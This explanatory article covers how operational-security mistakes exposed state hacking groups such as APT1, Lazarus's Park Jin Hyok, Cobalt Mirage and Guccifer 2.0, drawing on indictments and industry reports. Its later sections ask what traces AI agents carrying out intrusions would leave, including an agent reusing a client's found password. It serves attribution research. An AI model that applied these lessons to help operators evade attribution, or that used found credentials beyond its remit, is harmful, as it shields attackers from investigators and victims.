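# Operational-security mistakes that exposed state hacking groups, and whether AI agents would make them

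## How a mistake identifies a hacking group

Operational security, or opsec, is the set of habits and tools that keep others from tracing an operation back to whoever runs it. A state hacking group is a team that breaks into computers for a government over a long period. The security industry calls such a team an advanced persistent threat (APT), hence names like APT1 and APT28.

Opsec is hard because campaigns last so long. Yuldoshkhujaev, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *A Decade-long Landscape of Advanced Persistent Threats*, collected 1,509 public reports from 2014 to 2023 and could work out a duration for 235 campaigns. About half ran for longer than 137 days, and the longest ran for 1,766. Throughout that time, an operator has to keep identifying traces out of every login, payment and file. Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, argue that a single mistake by an intruder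 may be enough to identify them, which reverses the common saying that a defender has to be right every time and an attacker only once.

The mistakes are often small, such as registering a server with a personal email address or leaving a language setting in a file. Whoever ran Guccifer 2.0, the online persona that published documents stolen from US Democrats in 2016, reportedly once logged in without using a VPN to hide where they were connecting from. Since 2025 some attackers have handed much of their work to AI agents, and it isn't clear which of these mistakes an agent would repeat.

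### Three levels of attribution

Attribution means deciding who was behind an intrusion. The answer can be a cluster of activity, an organisation or a named person, and the group called Sandworm has been all three:

- **Cluster:** Sandworm is a set of intrusions that analysts grouped together because the technical evidence overlapped.
- **Organisation:** Sandworm is Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. The US, British and other governments blamed the unit for attacks on Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and 2016.
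- **Person:** the US Justice Department charged six individual GRU officers.

Analysts can define a cluster without knowing anything about the people behind it. The security firm DomainTools describes cluster names as placeholders based on how analysts sorted their evidence, not on anything about the intruders. Different firms sort evidence differently. Saha, Mattei and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners for *Expert Insights into Advanced Persistent Threats*, and 13 complained that the same group goes by different names. Hilt's *Threat Attribution Framework* describes one remedy, a temporary stage that the firm TrendAI uses between grouping the activity and settling on a name.

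News reports usually name a country, which is more specific than a cluster but less specific than an organisation. DomainTools would prefer analysts to be more specific. Unit 74455 has a history of destructive attacks, while Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, has a history of quiet spying, so a victim who hears only "Russia" doesn't know which to prepare for. This warning seems right, though perhaps too strict. One practitioner whom Saha and colleagues interviewed would use the country alone to set priorities on a Ukrainian network, removing Russian intruders before Chinese ones because the Russians were more likely to wipe everything.

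Identifying a hacker doesn't necessarily identify the organisation behind an attack either. In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, Lin invents a case in which an attack on a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco comes from an 84-year-old woman's machine in Arkansas. The attacker is a man in Greece, a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian crime group. Two weeks earlier, the head of that group had dinner with a friend in Russia's security service, who complained about the San Francisco facility. An investigator could correctly name the man in Greece and still not know whether any government was responsible. Lin treats government responsibility as a partly legal and political question, so better forensics alone would not answer it.

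### Joining two sets of records

A trace is any record that an operation leaves behind, whoever holds it. Some traces are on the victim's machines, and others are held by companies the operator dealt with, such as the registrar that sold a domain name or the firm that rented out a server. Defenders also collect traces with honeypots, which are decoy systems they set up to watch attackers.

Investigators can rarely identify anyone from one set of records. They identify an operator by finding a link, which is a detail that appears in two sets and so ties both to the same operator.

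In the Putter Panda case, which the security firm CrowdStrike published in June 2014 and Rid and Buchanan retell, a chain of such links led from a cluster of breaches to a person and then to an organisation. Nathaniel Hartley, a researcher at the firm, started from a handle, "cpyy", that someone was using in a series of coordinated breaches. Registration data connected the handle to a man called Chen Ping, and blogs and an online photo album supplied more about him. A folder called "office" held portraits of Chen along with pictures of military hats, equipment and buildings. Hartley used the buildings to work out a location in Shanghai, and the address was the headquarters of Unit 61486 of the People's Liberation Army.

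Rid and Buchanan find this convincing because several kinds of source support it. They also report that the field was split over research into online personas, with staff at the rival firms FireEye and Kaspersky more sceptical of it. A handle alone is weak evidence, since two people can use the same one, so this identification relied heavily on the photographs.

Other links don't identify a person. Groups often reuse infrastructure (the servers, domains, accounts and payment methods an operation runs on) because replacing it takes money and effort. An investigator who finds the same server behind two break-ins can link them, but this only produces a larger cluster. The investigator can get a name only if one of the two sets of records comes from somewhere the operator was a private individual, a customer or an employee.

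### How much a trace is worth

To see how traces add up, suppose that 10,000 people could have carried out an intrusion and one of them did. Each trace rules out everyone who doesn't fit it. Each halving of the pool counts as one bit, so a trace that leaves a quarter of the candidates is worth two bits. Getting from 10,000 candidates to one takes log₂(10,000), or about 13.3 bits.

| Trace | Share of the remaining pool that fits | Candidates left | Bits |
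| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commands arrive in office hours for one band of time zones | 1 in 4 | 2,500 | 2.00 |
| A file carries a particular language setting | 1 in 5 | 500 | 2.32 |
| The malware is a tool that few teams possess | 1 in 10 | 50 | 3.32 |
| The email address behind a server also appears on a personal profile | 1 in 50 | 1 | 5.64 |

The email address counts for only 5.64 bits because it was found last. Had the investigator found it first, it alone would have cut the pool from 10,000 people to one, and the other three traces would only have confirmed the result. A single bad mistake can therefore outweigh months of careful work. But the address narrows the pool only if it also appears on a personal profile that the investigator can find.

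Investigators can use an attack's traces to narrow the list of suspects even when the hackers made no mistake. A practitioner told Saha and colleagues that network addresses and their locations can cut the candidates to "a few possibilities". The sabotage software Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, had to be tested on centrifuges of the same model, and Rid and Buchanan point out that few governments could have done that.

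The table calculates each share from the pool that is left, but in practice an investigator may only know the share for the whole population. Suppose 2,000 of the original 10,000 people use the language in question. If language were unrelated to location, 500 of them would be among the 2,500 people in the right time zones. But people who speak a language tend to live near each other, so the true number might be 1,250. The second trace would then provide one bit of information instead of 2.32, and an analyst who multiplied the two shares together would be far too confident.

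The other problem is the false flag, a trace planted to point to somebody else. If the language setting was planted, using it to narrow the list of suspects rules out the guilty person, and every later step only narrows down a list of innocent people. Rid and Buchanan consider working hours and language settings easy to fake, although investigators use them to support conclusions they have reached in other ways.

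### Exposure without an operator's mistake

Groups are also discovered in ways that have little to do with the operator's opsec. Most commonly, a victim detects the intrusion. Lin observes that, apart from routine inspections, nobody investigates without a clue that something went wrong. But detection alone doesn't identify the intruder. One practitioner told Saha and colleagues that the question of who did it comes "right at the end, if at all", because clients mostly want to hear that the attackers are gone.

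A mistake can also identify an intruder without having helped the victim notice the attack. *OPSEC Failures* (Cardiet, 2026) examines four cases, one North Korean and three criminal, and concludes that each mistake became public through later research and that none was caught by the victim's own monitoring. Cardiet works for Vectra AI, which sells detection products, and one case fits the claim badly because the intruders had entered a honeypot. The general point still holds, since a reused alias can lead a researcher to a name months later but doesn't trigger an alarm on the victim's network.

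Insiders can also expose a hacking group. Trellix's *From the Shadows to the Headlines* reviews a decade of leaks, including the CIA hacking tools that WikiLeaks published in 2017 as "Vault 7". A US court convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA software engineer, of that leak in 2022. In early 2024, a leak from i-Soon, a Chinese contractor, exposed contracts and chat logs in which employees complained about their jobs. Perfect discipline during an intrusion would not have prevented either leak.

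Hackers are also exposed when someone breaks into their systems. In 2015 an outsider broke into Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spyware to governments, and published its emails, source code and customer lists. Sometimes it isn't known how the material got out. The "Shadow Brokers" released tools belonging to the US National Security Agency in 2016 and 2017, and according to Trellix, theories about who was responsible still range from a foreign intelligence service to an insider.

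The North Korean case that Cardiet describes belongs in two categories at once. A developer's machine picked up LummaC2, a common piece of malware that steals passwords, and the stolen data let investigators tie the machine to infrastructure from the theft at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. Somebody else's malware did the exposing. It exposed so much because the developer kept tools, phishing domains and credentials all on one computer, which is an opsec mistake. (Cardiet warns that the reporting on this one is second-hand.)

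### The records that an AI agent adds

When software carries out the intrusion, investigators have more records to link. A model is the trained AI system that chooses what to write or do next. An agent is a model that carries out a task by using tools over many steps, and the harness is the software that gives the model its tools, runs its commands and returns the results. The provider is the company that runs a model on its own computers and serves it to customers. The harness usually writes the session log, the stored record of the agent's instructions, actions and results, to the attacker's own machine or a rented server. The reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working out what to do. It is produced on the provider's computers, and the provider may pass the customer all of it, a summary or nothing. The provider also has the customer's account and payment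 details and, for as long as it keeps them, the requests and replies. If an attacker downloads a model and runs it privately, there is no provider, and only the attacker has these records. The victim has records only of what the agent did on the victim's systems, but these may still be enough for fingerprinting, which means identifying a model or harness from the way it behaves.

### Why nobody can give a rate of mistakes

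The public record contains only groups that somebody caught and wrote about, so published cases alone can't establish what share of all groups make identifying mistakes. Suppose researchers have published on 100 groups, 80 of which made such a mistake. The share is 80% if those are all the groups there are, but 8% if another 900 exist that never made one and were never discovered.

The public record is probably missing a lot. Avgetidis, Faulkenberry and colleagues (2025), in *From Concealment to Exposure*, note that state hacking groups stay undetected for far longer than ordinary criminals do. Rid and Buchanan acknowledge that governments keep some of the most significant attribution work classified. According to *A tale of two cybers* (2020), security firms neglect attacks on civil society for commercial reasons, leaving a "truncated sample" of what goes on. Reports also arrive late. Yuldoshkhujaev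 and colleagues found 207 reports for 2020 and only 74 for 2023, and they suspect that many recent incidents remain unreported.

They still regard their collection as representative enough to reflect the wider picture. That may be true for questions such as which countries get attacked, but it can't be true for mistakes. Making a mistake is one of the things that puts a group in the collection, so careless groups will be overrepresented. A practitioner whom Saha and colleagues interviewed had seen operations with an "A team" and a "B team", and it was usually the B team that exposed them.

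Rid and Buchanan report that the most convincing published evidence in the cases they examined came from an operator's mistake or from a failure to consider what traces a method would leave. They also write that adversaries "reliably make mistakes". These cases cannot support that broader claim, because an adversary who made no mistakes would be much less likely to appear among them.

Investigators find the one login that came from the wrong address, but even for a well-documented group, they seldom know how many logins were made without a mistake. They therefore can't calculate a human error rate to compare with an AI agent's.

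## Personal accounts and reused names

Investigators identify an operator by name most quickly when the operator uses something from their private life or an earlier job in the operation, such as a nickname, an email address, a phone or a client's server.

The strength of such a link depends on what the operator reused. A nickname alone is the weakest evidence, so investigators want the two accounts to share something else, such as a city or an interest in hacking tools. A shared recovery email is much stronger evidence, because the provider sends password reset links to that address. Whoever controls it can take over the account, and few people would give a stranger that power. A phone number that receives login codes works in a similar way, except that somebody also needs the phone at hand when the code arrives.

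A real name in a file usually gets there by accident. Word processors and PDF programs copy the user's name from their settings into the file's metadata, the descriptive data stored with its contents. An investigator who finds a name there still has to work out which person of that name it refers to. The name is also easy to fake, since anyone can type somebody else's name into the settings.

### APT1

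*APT1* (2013), a report by the American security firm Mandiant, publicly tied a hacking group to a single unit of the Chinese army, Unit 61398 in Shanghai (a different unit from Putter Panda, which was also in Shanghai). Mandiant found that the group had stolen from 141 organisations since 2006, and profiled three of its operators.

The best known is UglyGorilla. In January 2004 the Chinese army's newspaper hosted an online question session with a professor of military technology, and a user with the nickname Greenfield asked him whether China had "cyber troops". The user's forum profile listed the email address uglygorilla@163.com and the real name "JackWang". From there the trail ran through four more sets of records:

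- In October 2004 somebody used the same email address to register hugesoft.org, a domain that APT1 still controlled in 2013.
- In 2006 a user called "uglygorilla" uploaded a bulk email tool to a Chinese site for programmers. The account details included the real name Wang Dong.
- In 2007 the author of a new piece of APT1 malware signed it "Writed by UglyGorilla".
- In 2011 the activist group Anonymous published the user list of rootkit.com, a security research site. It included an "uglygorilla" with the same email address, who had signed up from a network address in a Shanghai range that APT1 used.

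The email address is the main evidence, because it ties the army forum, the attack domain and the rootkit.com account to whoever had the password. Only the nickname links these to the programmers' site, where the full name comes from. Mandiant points out that "JackWang" fits that name, since Chinese surnames come first and many Chinese people pick an English first name. But Wang is one of the most common surnames in China, so the match adds little evidence. Mandiant had a strong case that one person was behind the nickname, but a weaker case for his name.

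Mandiant got less far in identifying the other two operators. One, whom it called DOTA, created dozens of email accounts, and Mandiant watched him create one of them from a hijacked computer. Google texted a code to a Shanghai mobile number, and DOTA typed it in within seconds, so he probably had the phone with him. That was good evidence of his location, but getting his name from the number would have required the phone company's customer records. DOTA also used the password "2j3c1k", which Mandiant reads as the Chinese initials for 2nd Bureau (Unit 61398), 3rd Division, 1st Section. This is a clever guess, but it only concerns the organisation, and other operators may have used the same password.

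The third operator, SuperHard, had a rootkit.com account under the address mei_qiang_82. Mandiant inferred that he was a man called Mei Qiang, born in 1982. It found several people online who fitted that description but couldn't tell which of them was SuperHard.

The main evidence linking APT1 to the army unit came from login records, not from these profiles. APT1 relayed its attacks through hijacked computers in other countries, and between January 2011 and January 2013 Mandiant counted 1,905 logins to those computers through Remote Desktop, Microsoft's tool for controlling a machine from a distance. The logins came from 832 network addresses, of which 817 were Chinese, including 790 in Shanghai. Remote Desktop automatically passes on the user's keyboard setting, which was Simplified Chinese in 1,849 of the sessions (97%). Mandiant also recorded 767 uses of a tool that forwarded victims'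 traffic to an operator's own machine. The operators had typed in 614 different destination addresses, and all but one were in the same Shanghai address ranges.

An operator who logs in a hundred times from one office computer sends the same keyboard setting each time, so the 1,849 sessions aren't 1,849 separate pieces of evidence about language. The number of sessions is more useful as evidence that nobody planted the setting. Mandiant argues that an impostor would have had to keep up the act for years without a slip, in places where victims weren't expected to look.

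Mandiant could trace APT1's network addresses only to a part of Shanghai. To identify the group, it compared APT1 with public information about Unit 61398's location in the Pudong district, size, need for English speakers and mission. Mandiant concluded that either APT1 was the unit, or a second secret organisation was doing the same work right outside the unit's gates. A contractor working with the unit would fall between these two possibilities, but the match is still hard to dismiss.

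Mandiant therefore identified the organisation with some confidence and one person with rather less. In May 2014 a US grand jury charged five officers of Unit 61398. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Wang Dong* (2014) lists the first defendant as Wang Dong, "a.k.a." Jack Wang and UglyGorilla, and includes photographs of all five men. The UglyGorilla alias supports Mandiant's identification of Wang, but it isn't wholly independent evidence, because prosecutors had had more than a year to read Mandiant's report. Neither DOTA nor SuperHard appears among the defendants' aliases. The charges were the first the United States had brought against known state actors for hacking, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations*. China responded by summoning the US ambassador.

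Some of these mistakes came from vanity, since nobody has to sign malware, but more came from convenience. China blocks Facebook and Twitter, and Mandiant observes that the easiest way for an operator to reach them was to log in from the attack infrastructure, which was already outside the country.

### Park Jin Hyok

Park Jin Hyok is a North Korean programmer whom the United States charged over the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, the 2016 theft of $81 million from Bangladesh Bank and the 2017 WannaCry ransomware. Security firms called the group behind these attacks Lazarus. *United States of America v. Park Jin Hyok* (Shields, 2018), an FBI agent's affidavit of more than 170 pages, sets out the evidence.

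In this case, the link came from Park's day job at Chosun Expo, a front company for the North Korean government. From about 2011 to 2013, the company stationed him in Dalian, a Chinese city near the border, where he and his colleagues wrote software for ordinary paying clients. Some of these clients knew they were hiring North Koreans, and Park had no need to hide from them. In January 2011, his manager sent one client Park's résumé, which included his photograph, date of birth and university.

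Shields sorts the group's accounts into the Chosun Expo accounts, where Park used his real name, and operational accounts, which the group used for hacking. Some of the operational accounts belonged to "Kim Hyon Woo", probably an invented person. The chain between Park and the attacks went like this:

1. Somebody in Dalian opened the email account surigaemind in September 2010 under the name "Jin Hyok Park". Park's manager later gave it to a client as the address for "Mr. Jin".
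2. A second Chosun Expo account, ttykim1018, had 41 contacts. For just two of them, the user had set up a service that reports when the recipient opens an email. One was surigaemind. The other was tty198410, a "Kim Hyon Woo" account.
3. The online storage belonging to tty198410 held a password-protected archive from August 2013. The only other account with access to it was ttykim1018, which had permission to edit it.
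4. Somebody used tty198410 to open the Facebook page of "Andoson David", which sent malware to people connected with *The Interview*, Sony's comedy about North Korea's leader. It was also the backup address for watsonhenny, another account that the group used against Sony.

The recovery email address for tty198410 provided a second link. That address, hyon_u, was in the address book of yet another Chosun Expo account.

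The locked archive is the most important link, because two strangers are very unlikely to share both a locked file and its password. Shared VPN addresses are weaker evidence. Shields had gathered records on roughly 1,000 accounts, which make about 500,000 possible pairs. If one unrelated pair in 100,000 happened to use the same VPN address at some point, an investigator would expect about five meaningless matches. Several of the affidavit's lesser links are matches of this kind, including a Swiss address that both sets of accounts used on different days in 2015. Shields argues that this is unlikely to be a coincidence, and he may well be right, but it couldn't have supported the case by itself.

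Shields writes that the archive points to one person using both accounts, or at least to close associates. Several people shared these accounts. In 2015, for example, someone other than Park was using watsonhenny to arrange commodity shipments and presenting himself as a North Korean diplomat. Shields therefore concludes that Park was one of the people with access to the "Kim Hyon Woo" accounts and a member of the conspiracy, but doesn't claim that Park typed any particular command. The evidence is strongest for the organisation, since each additional person sharing the accounts strengthens their link to the North Korean state while weakening their link to Park.

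The group did try to keep the two sets of accounts apart, and Shields says that it often succeeded. A security firm would probably never have noticed the failures, because address books and file permissions are stored on the providers' computers. The FBI obtained them with about 100 search warrants and some 85 formal requests to other countries. Anyone could have found UglyGorilla's mistakes by searching for them, but only a government with legal power over the companies Park used could have seen his.

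In 2013 Chosun Expo staff in Dalian were using a Windows server in the United States that they had set up for a client's website project. They later made the mistake of logging in to their own email and social media accounts through it, and were still doing so in October 2016. Once, somebody logged in to an account through the server a few seconds after logging out of the same account from a North Korean IP address.

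Park had apparently returned to North Korea before the Sony attack. In December 2020, a grand jury charged him again, this time with two other North Koreans, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Jon Chang Hyok* (2020).

### Cobalt Mirage and the name in the ransom note

Cobalt Mirage is an Iranian group that broke into organisations, encrypted their files and demanded payment. Secureworks' *Opsec Mistakes Reveal COBALT MIRAGE Threat Actors* describes how the security firm investigated one of the group's attacks in June 2022. The intruders had deleted tools and logs before they left. They normally left their demands in a plain text file, but this time they had also made copies of a PDF. They deleted every copy except one, in the folder where they kept their tools. Its metadata gave the author as "ahmad khatibi", the creation date as 17 December 2021 and the time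 zone as Iran's.

LinkedIn listed an Ahmad Khatibi as chief executive of an Iranian company called Afkar System. Secureworks did not stop at this match, since a rival who wanted to embarrass Khatibi or blame Iran could have typed his name into the file.

Secureworks checked the name in the PDF against a leak by Lab_Dookhtegan, an anonymous opponent of the Iranian government. Lab_Dookhtegan had been publishing material about Iranian hackers since 2019, including genuine source code. On 23 June 2022 it posted that Khatibi and Afkar System worked for the intelligence arm of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Secureworks took this as a sign that the name was real.

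The match between the leak and the ransom note makes a random frame-up very unlikely. If somebody wanted a scapegoat and picked at random from 5,000 people who run Iranian technology firms, while the leaker independently named ten, the chance of both naming the same man would be 1 in 500. The match is much weaker evidence against a frame-up by somebody with inside knowledge of the IRGC's contractors. That person would choose a contractor on purpose, and the leak would then match whether or not Khatibi had anything to do with the ransom note. Secureworks acknowledges that it doesn't know where Lab_Dookhtegan gets its information.

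The dates are some evidence that the PDF's author didn't copy the name from the June 2022 post, since the PDF's metadata dates it to December 2021. But a metadata date is about as easy to fake as a name, and Secureworks says only that this one appears authentic. Secureworks also notes that Iranian operators have exposed themselves before, which is weaker evidence because the public record is so selective.

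Secureworks also had better evidence that didn't involve the PDF. In April 2022 Lab_Dookhtegan had also named two other companies, Najee Technology and Secnerd, and Secureworks could check part of that claim independently. Hosting and registration records led from two of the group's domains to a server that hosted both companies' websites. A code-sharing site on a related domain had a user called "unkn19wn". The registration for Najee's website listed the name Mansour Ahmadi and a Gmail address with the same odd spelling. Iranian company records list Ahmadi as Najee's chief executive, and old pages on Najee's site also connected him with the nickname. The registration email was the main evidence identifying Ahmadi. These findings supported the identification of Khatibi only indirectly, because the leaker had been right to name Najee and was therefore more likely to be right about Afkar System.

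Secureworks had linked the cluster to three companies and two people, but it could not confirm that any of them worked for the IRGC.

On 14 September 2022 the US government imposed sanctions on Khatibi, Ahmadi, eight others and two of the companies, and unsealed charges against Khatibi, Ahmadi and a third man. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions IRGC-Affiliated Cyber Actors for Roles in Ransomware Activity* (2022), Khatibi had leased servers for the group, taken part in break-ins and negotiated with victims. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Iranian Nationals Charged with Engaging in Computer Intrusions and Ransomware-Style Extortion* adds that he demanded $50,000 from an accounting firm in New Jersey. The allegations cover many months of activity, which would be far harder to fake than a name in a file. If they are true, the frame-up theory is wrong.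 But no court has tested them, because all three men were still at large abroad. The State Department offered up to $10 million for information on their whereabouts.

The men have been identified, but it is unclear whom they were working for when they demanded ransoms. The U.S. Department of the Treasury calls them affiliates of the IRGC. In the Justice Department's announcement, an official instead describes Iran as a safe haven for criminals "acting for personal gain". Secureworks thinks both could be true, with contractors spying for the government and running a ransomware business on the side. Khatibi is a real example of the situation Lin described with an invented man in Greece.

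### What an AI agent has instead of a private life

An AI agent has no personal past, such as a question to a professor on an army forum in 2004 or a favourite nickname from its teens, and it has no personal phone. Any similar identifying details would have to come from the computer it runs on and from what its harness gives it, most likely passwords, accounts and working files left over from other tasks.

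Chosun Expo's use of its client's server is the closest human parallel. A freelancer might use one agent on one computer to work on a client's website in the morning and carry out a break-in in the afternoon. Needing somewhere to put the stolen files, the agent might find the client's cloud storage password in a folder and use it because it works. The storage company would then have a record linking the break-in to the website job. A human could do the same out of laziness, but would at least know that the password belonged to the website job. The agent would know this only if something in its instructions or files made it clear. Several agents sharing one password could create the same kind of link.

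Some of the older mistakes would also still happen with AI agents. If Khatibi had asked an agent to write the ransom note on his own computer, the PDF software might still have filled in his name. An agent would have less reason than a person to sign its malware, but it might copy the operator's nickname from existing code.

In all of these cases the link leads to a person or a company, possibly the wrong one, since there is no private individual behind the agent to find. The owner of the cloud storage would look guilty, although nobody had tried to frame anyone. Chosun Expo's client was in a similar position because North Korean operators logged in through a server set up for the client's project. Investigators could explain the server because one of Park's colleagues had described it in an email.

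## Missed VPNs, reused infrastructure and open servers

An operator who never mixes work with private life can still expose a group through the machines, accounts and money that an operation runs on. Three mistakes of this kind turn up repeatedly in published cases. News reports tend to call all of them sloppiness, but they leave different records with different people:

| Mistake | Who gets the record | What the record contains |
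| --- | --- | --- |
| Connecting without the usual relay | The website or company at the other end | The operator's own network address |
| Using the same server, domain or funds for two purposes | Hosting firms, domain registrars, payment services and sometimes the public | A link between two activities that looked separate |
| Leaving a working machine open to the internet | Anyone who comes across it | Tools, stolen files and the commands the operator typed |

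A relay is a computer that passes traffic along, such as a VPN server, a commercial proxy or a hijacked machine. When an operator visits a website through a relay, the site records the relay's IP address (its numerical address on the network) instead of the operator's. This hides the operator from the website, but not from someone with access to the relay's records. APT1's operators used their relays as intended, but Mandiant still saw Shanghai addresses because it had records from the hijacked machines that served as relays.

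None of these mistakes stops an operation from working. A login succeeds without a VPN, and a server still runs when strangers can read its files. The operator gets no error message and may first learn of the mistake from a researcher's report.

### Guccifer 2.0

On 14 June 2016, the Democratic National Committee (DNC), which runs the US Democratic Party, announced that Russian government hackers had broken into its network. The next day, someone using the name Guccifer 2.0 started a blog, claimed to be a lone Romanian hacker and posted stolen documents as proof.

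The persona was unconvincing from the start. According to VICE's *Guccifer 2.0 Was Always Sloppy*, metadata in the documents pointed to a computer set to Russian, and the persona used a cracked copy of Office 2007 that was popular in Russia. Its English was also poor. John Bambenek, a security researcher who had once run for the Illinois state senate as a Republican, received some of the stolen files directly. In The Parallax's *For want of a VPN, Guccifer 2.0 was lost*, he recalls that the first files contained Cyrillic text, which a Democratic campaign committee's own documents never would. Even so, Bambenek thought the persona was too clumsy with the media to be a Russian operative. After a VICE reporter challenged the persona's claim to be Romanian, the interviews stopped, the writing improved and the revealing metadata disappeared.

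These clues made the Romanian story hard to believe. But they fit any Russian speaker with a pirated copy of Office, and an impostor could have planted them. Network addresses didn't help much at first either. In 2016 the security firm ThreatConnect traced the persona to Elite VPN, a Russian service, but couldn't trace it past an address in France that the service owned, because the VPN hid the user's own address.

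In March 2018, Ackerman and Poulsen (2018) reported in *‘Lone DNC Hacker’ Guccifer 2.0 Slipped Up*, published by the US news site the Daily Beast, that the Guccifer 2.0 persona was a GRU officer. According to a passage reprinted by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, the operator once failed to switch on the VPN before logging in, which left a Moscow IP address in the server logs of an American social media company. Investigators traced that address to a particular officer at the GRU's headquarters on Grizodubovoy Street.

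This account relies on anonymous sources, who didn't name the officer. Twitter and WordPress, the persona's favourite outlets, would not comment. A day later, Morris (2018) treated the matter as settled in *The Mysterious DNC Hacker Has Been Confirmed as a Russian Intelligence Front*, but relied on the Daily Beast's report, so the article isn't independent confirmation.

VICE pointed out that it wasn't known how investigators had got from the IP address to specific people. An IP address usually leads to a building or an organisation's network, which many people may share. VICE also recalled reports that Dutch intelligence had penetrated a Russian hacking team and could watch the hackers through their office's security cameras. If the US government had a source like that, the login may have mattered less than the headlines suggested.

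On 13 July 2018 a US grand jury charged 12 GRU officers. The 29-page indictment, *United States of America v. Viktor Borisovich Netyksho* (2018), does not mention the login, as *What Mueller’s Latest Indictment Reveals About Russian and U.S. Spycraft* noted soon afterwards. The omission isn't strong evidence against the story, since prosecutors don't have to reveal everything they know. But the indictment doesn't support the story's details either. It places the two GRU units involved at 20 Komsomolskiy Prospekt and 22 Kirova Street, not on Grizodubovoy Street, and does not identify which officer wrote as Guccifer 2.0. The report of the login is plausible, but it comes from one news outlet, and the indictment neither confirms nor contradicts it.

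The indictment does contain better evidence. Between 4:19 and 4:56 pm Moscow time on 15 June 2016, somebody logged in to a Moscow server that Unit 74455 managed and searched for a series of phrases. At 7:02 pm, Guccifer 2.0 published his first post. The grand jury lists seven of the searches, and five appear in the post, including "worldwide known" and "company's competence". "Some hundreds of sheets" appears there as "some hundred sheets". Another search was Russian for "widely known translation", which suggests the writer was checking his English.

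Anybody could have searched for these phrases after reading the post, but only someone who knew what it would contain had a reason to search for them two hours earlier. The indictment doesn't explain how investigators learned of the searches, and its contents are allegations rather than a court's findings. If the allegation is accurate, it ties the persona to a particular military unit even without the evidence from the missed VPN.

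### How the money joined the accounts

The rest of the indictment's evidence on Guccifer 2.0 is mostly about reuse. The officers also ran DCLeaks, a website that posed as the work of American activists and published other stolen emails. The grand jury describes several things that connected the two personas with each other and with the break-ins:

| Shared item | One use | Another use |
| --- | --- | --- |
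| A pool of bitcoin | Bought the VPN account that later logged in to Guccifer 2.0's Twitter account | Leased the Malaysian server that hosted DCLeaks |
| A server | Opened that VPN account | Registered domains for hacking the Democrats |
| A bitcoin mining operation | Paid to register the DCLeaks domain | Paid for servers and domains in the phishing campaign |
| An email account | Registered a server whose lease drew on the same online account as the DCLeaks domain | Registered the link-shortening account behind the phishing email to Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman |
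| A password | Opened a locked part of the DCLeaks site | Guccifer 2.0 sent it to a US reporter |

The VPN hid where Guccifer 2.0 was connecting from on those occasions, but the payment for it linked him to DCLeaks. The U.S. Department of Justice singled out the mining operation when it announced the charges.

Bitcoin's public ledger lists every payment but identifies the parties only by strings of characters, so an investigator needs a second record to show what a payment was for. In this case, that record came from an email account with the username "gfadel47", which received a request on about 1 February 2016 to send exactly 0.026043 bitcoin to a particular address. A matching payment soon appeared on the ledger. Anyone with the email could then link the payment to the purchase and look for other payments from the same funds.

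The officers had tried to prevent this. They bought infrastructure through hundreds of email accounts, sometimes a new one for each purchase, under invented names and addresses such as "usa Denver AZ". But one mailbox, gfadel47, received payment requests from about 100 of those accounts, which linked them to each other. Somebody presumably had to keep track of the bills, and using a single mailbox was convenient.

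They also deleted records, such as the login history they wiped on 20 June 2016 from the server that controlled their malware. They could not delete entries in the ledger or records that other companies held.

### Why a VPN fails

A server log records the address a connection came from but not why that address was exposed, so it can't show that somebody forgot to turn on the VPN, as headlines about Guccifer 2.0 assumed. VPN software can also crash, or start only after the computer has gone online. Andrei Barysevich, who monitored criminals for the security firm Recorded Future, told The Parallax that no service can guarantee an unbroken connection, and that even the settings meant to block unprotected traffic fail "quite often".

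A small failure rate adds up over a long campaign. Suppose a relay fails in one login out of 1,000, whatever the cause, and the failures are independent. The chance of at least one exposed login over n logins is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is about 18% for 200 logins, 63% for 1,000 and 95% for 3,000.

An AI agent doesn't get tired or forget the way a person does at the end of a shift, but a crash would expose it just the same, and it might make 3,000 connections in an afternoon. Whoever set up its harness might also have routed its web browser through the relay but not its other tools. The agent would then expose the operator's address every time it used one of those tools, and it would have no reason to notice because the connections would all work.

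### The addresses behind the Sony attack

FBI director James Comey described a similar lapse in a speech about six weeks after the attack on Sony Pictures became public, when he tried to answer critics who doubted that North Korea was responsible. In *Addressing the Cyber Security Threat*, Comey (2015) said that the attackers had nearly always used proxies to send threatening emails and post statements, but that "several times they got sloppy" and connected directly, exposing IP addresses that only North Koreans used. He said the attackers might have forgotten or had a technical problem, and that they disconnected quickly once they noticed.

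Gizmodo reported that several security experts objected that an address that appears to be North Korean isn't necessarily in North Korea, and that investigators should look at the server or service behind it. The objection is fair, because a hijacked computer in Pyongyang would make an excellent relay for someone who wanted to frame the country. Comey offered no evidence against that possibility, saying only that the critics didn't have the facts he had.

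Some of those facts came out in 2018, in the affidavit against Park Jin Hyok. Shields counts two blocks of IP addresses as North Korean: 1,024 belonging to a company in Pyongyang, and 256 belonging to a Chinese company that North Korea has long leased or used. From early 2014 to the end of 2015, the group's activity came from four addresses in the larger block. In late March 2016 it moved to four others, each higher than the one it replaced by the same amount.

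That looks like an administrator renumbering a set of machines, which would mean the four belonged together. It doesn't rule out a frame-up, because hijacked machines would have moved along with the rest. Other activity from the addresses is more helpful. People used one address for malicious activity as well as their personal accounts and ordinary software projects, and used another to open Chosun Expo accounts under their real names. An impostor would have needed years of control over the same connections that North Korean programmers used for their own email.

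Sony's logs recorded a scan of one of its web servers from one of the four addresses on 22 September 2014, two months before the attack became visible. The address's user also browsed a Sony website several times over the following weeks. A single scan would hardly have stood out at the time, and it became useful only after investigators had connected the address with the rest of the campaign.

The group also reused machines. It had hijacked a US company's web server to store malware intended for people connected with *The Interview*, and on 5 December 2014 it used the same server to email an executive at another entertainment company links to stolen Sony data. In May 2015, someone using one of the four North Korean IP addresses connected to that server and, about three minutes later, opened an email account from the same address. Over the next few months, the account's user researched hacking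 topics online, including how to conceal an IP address.

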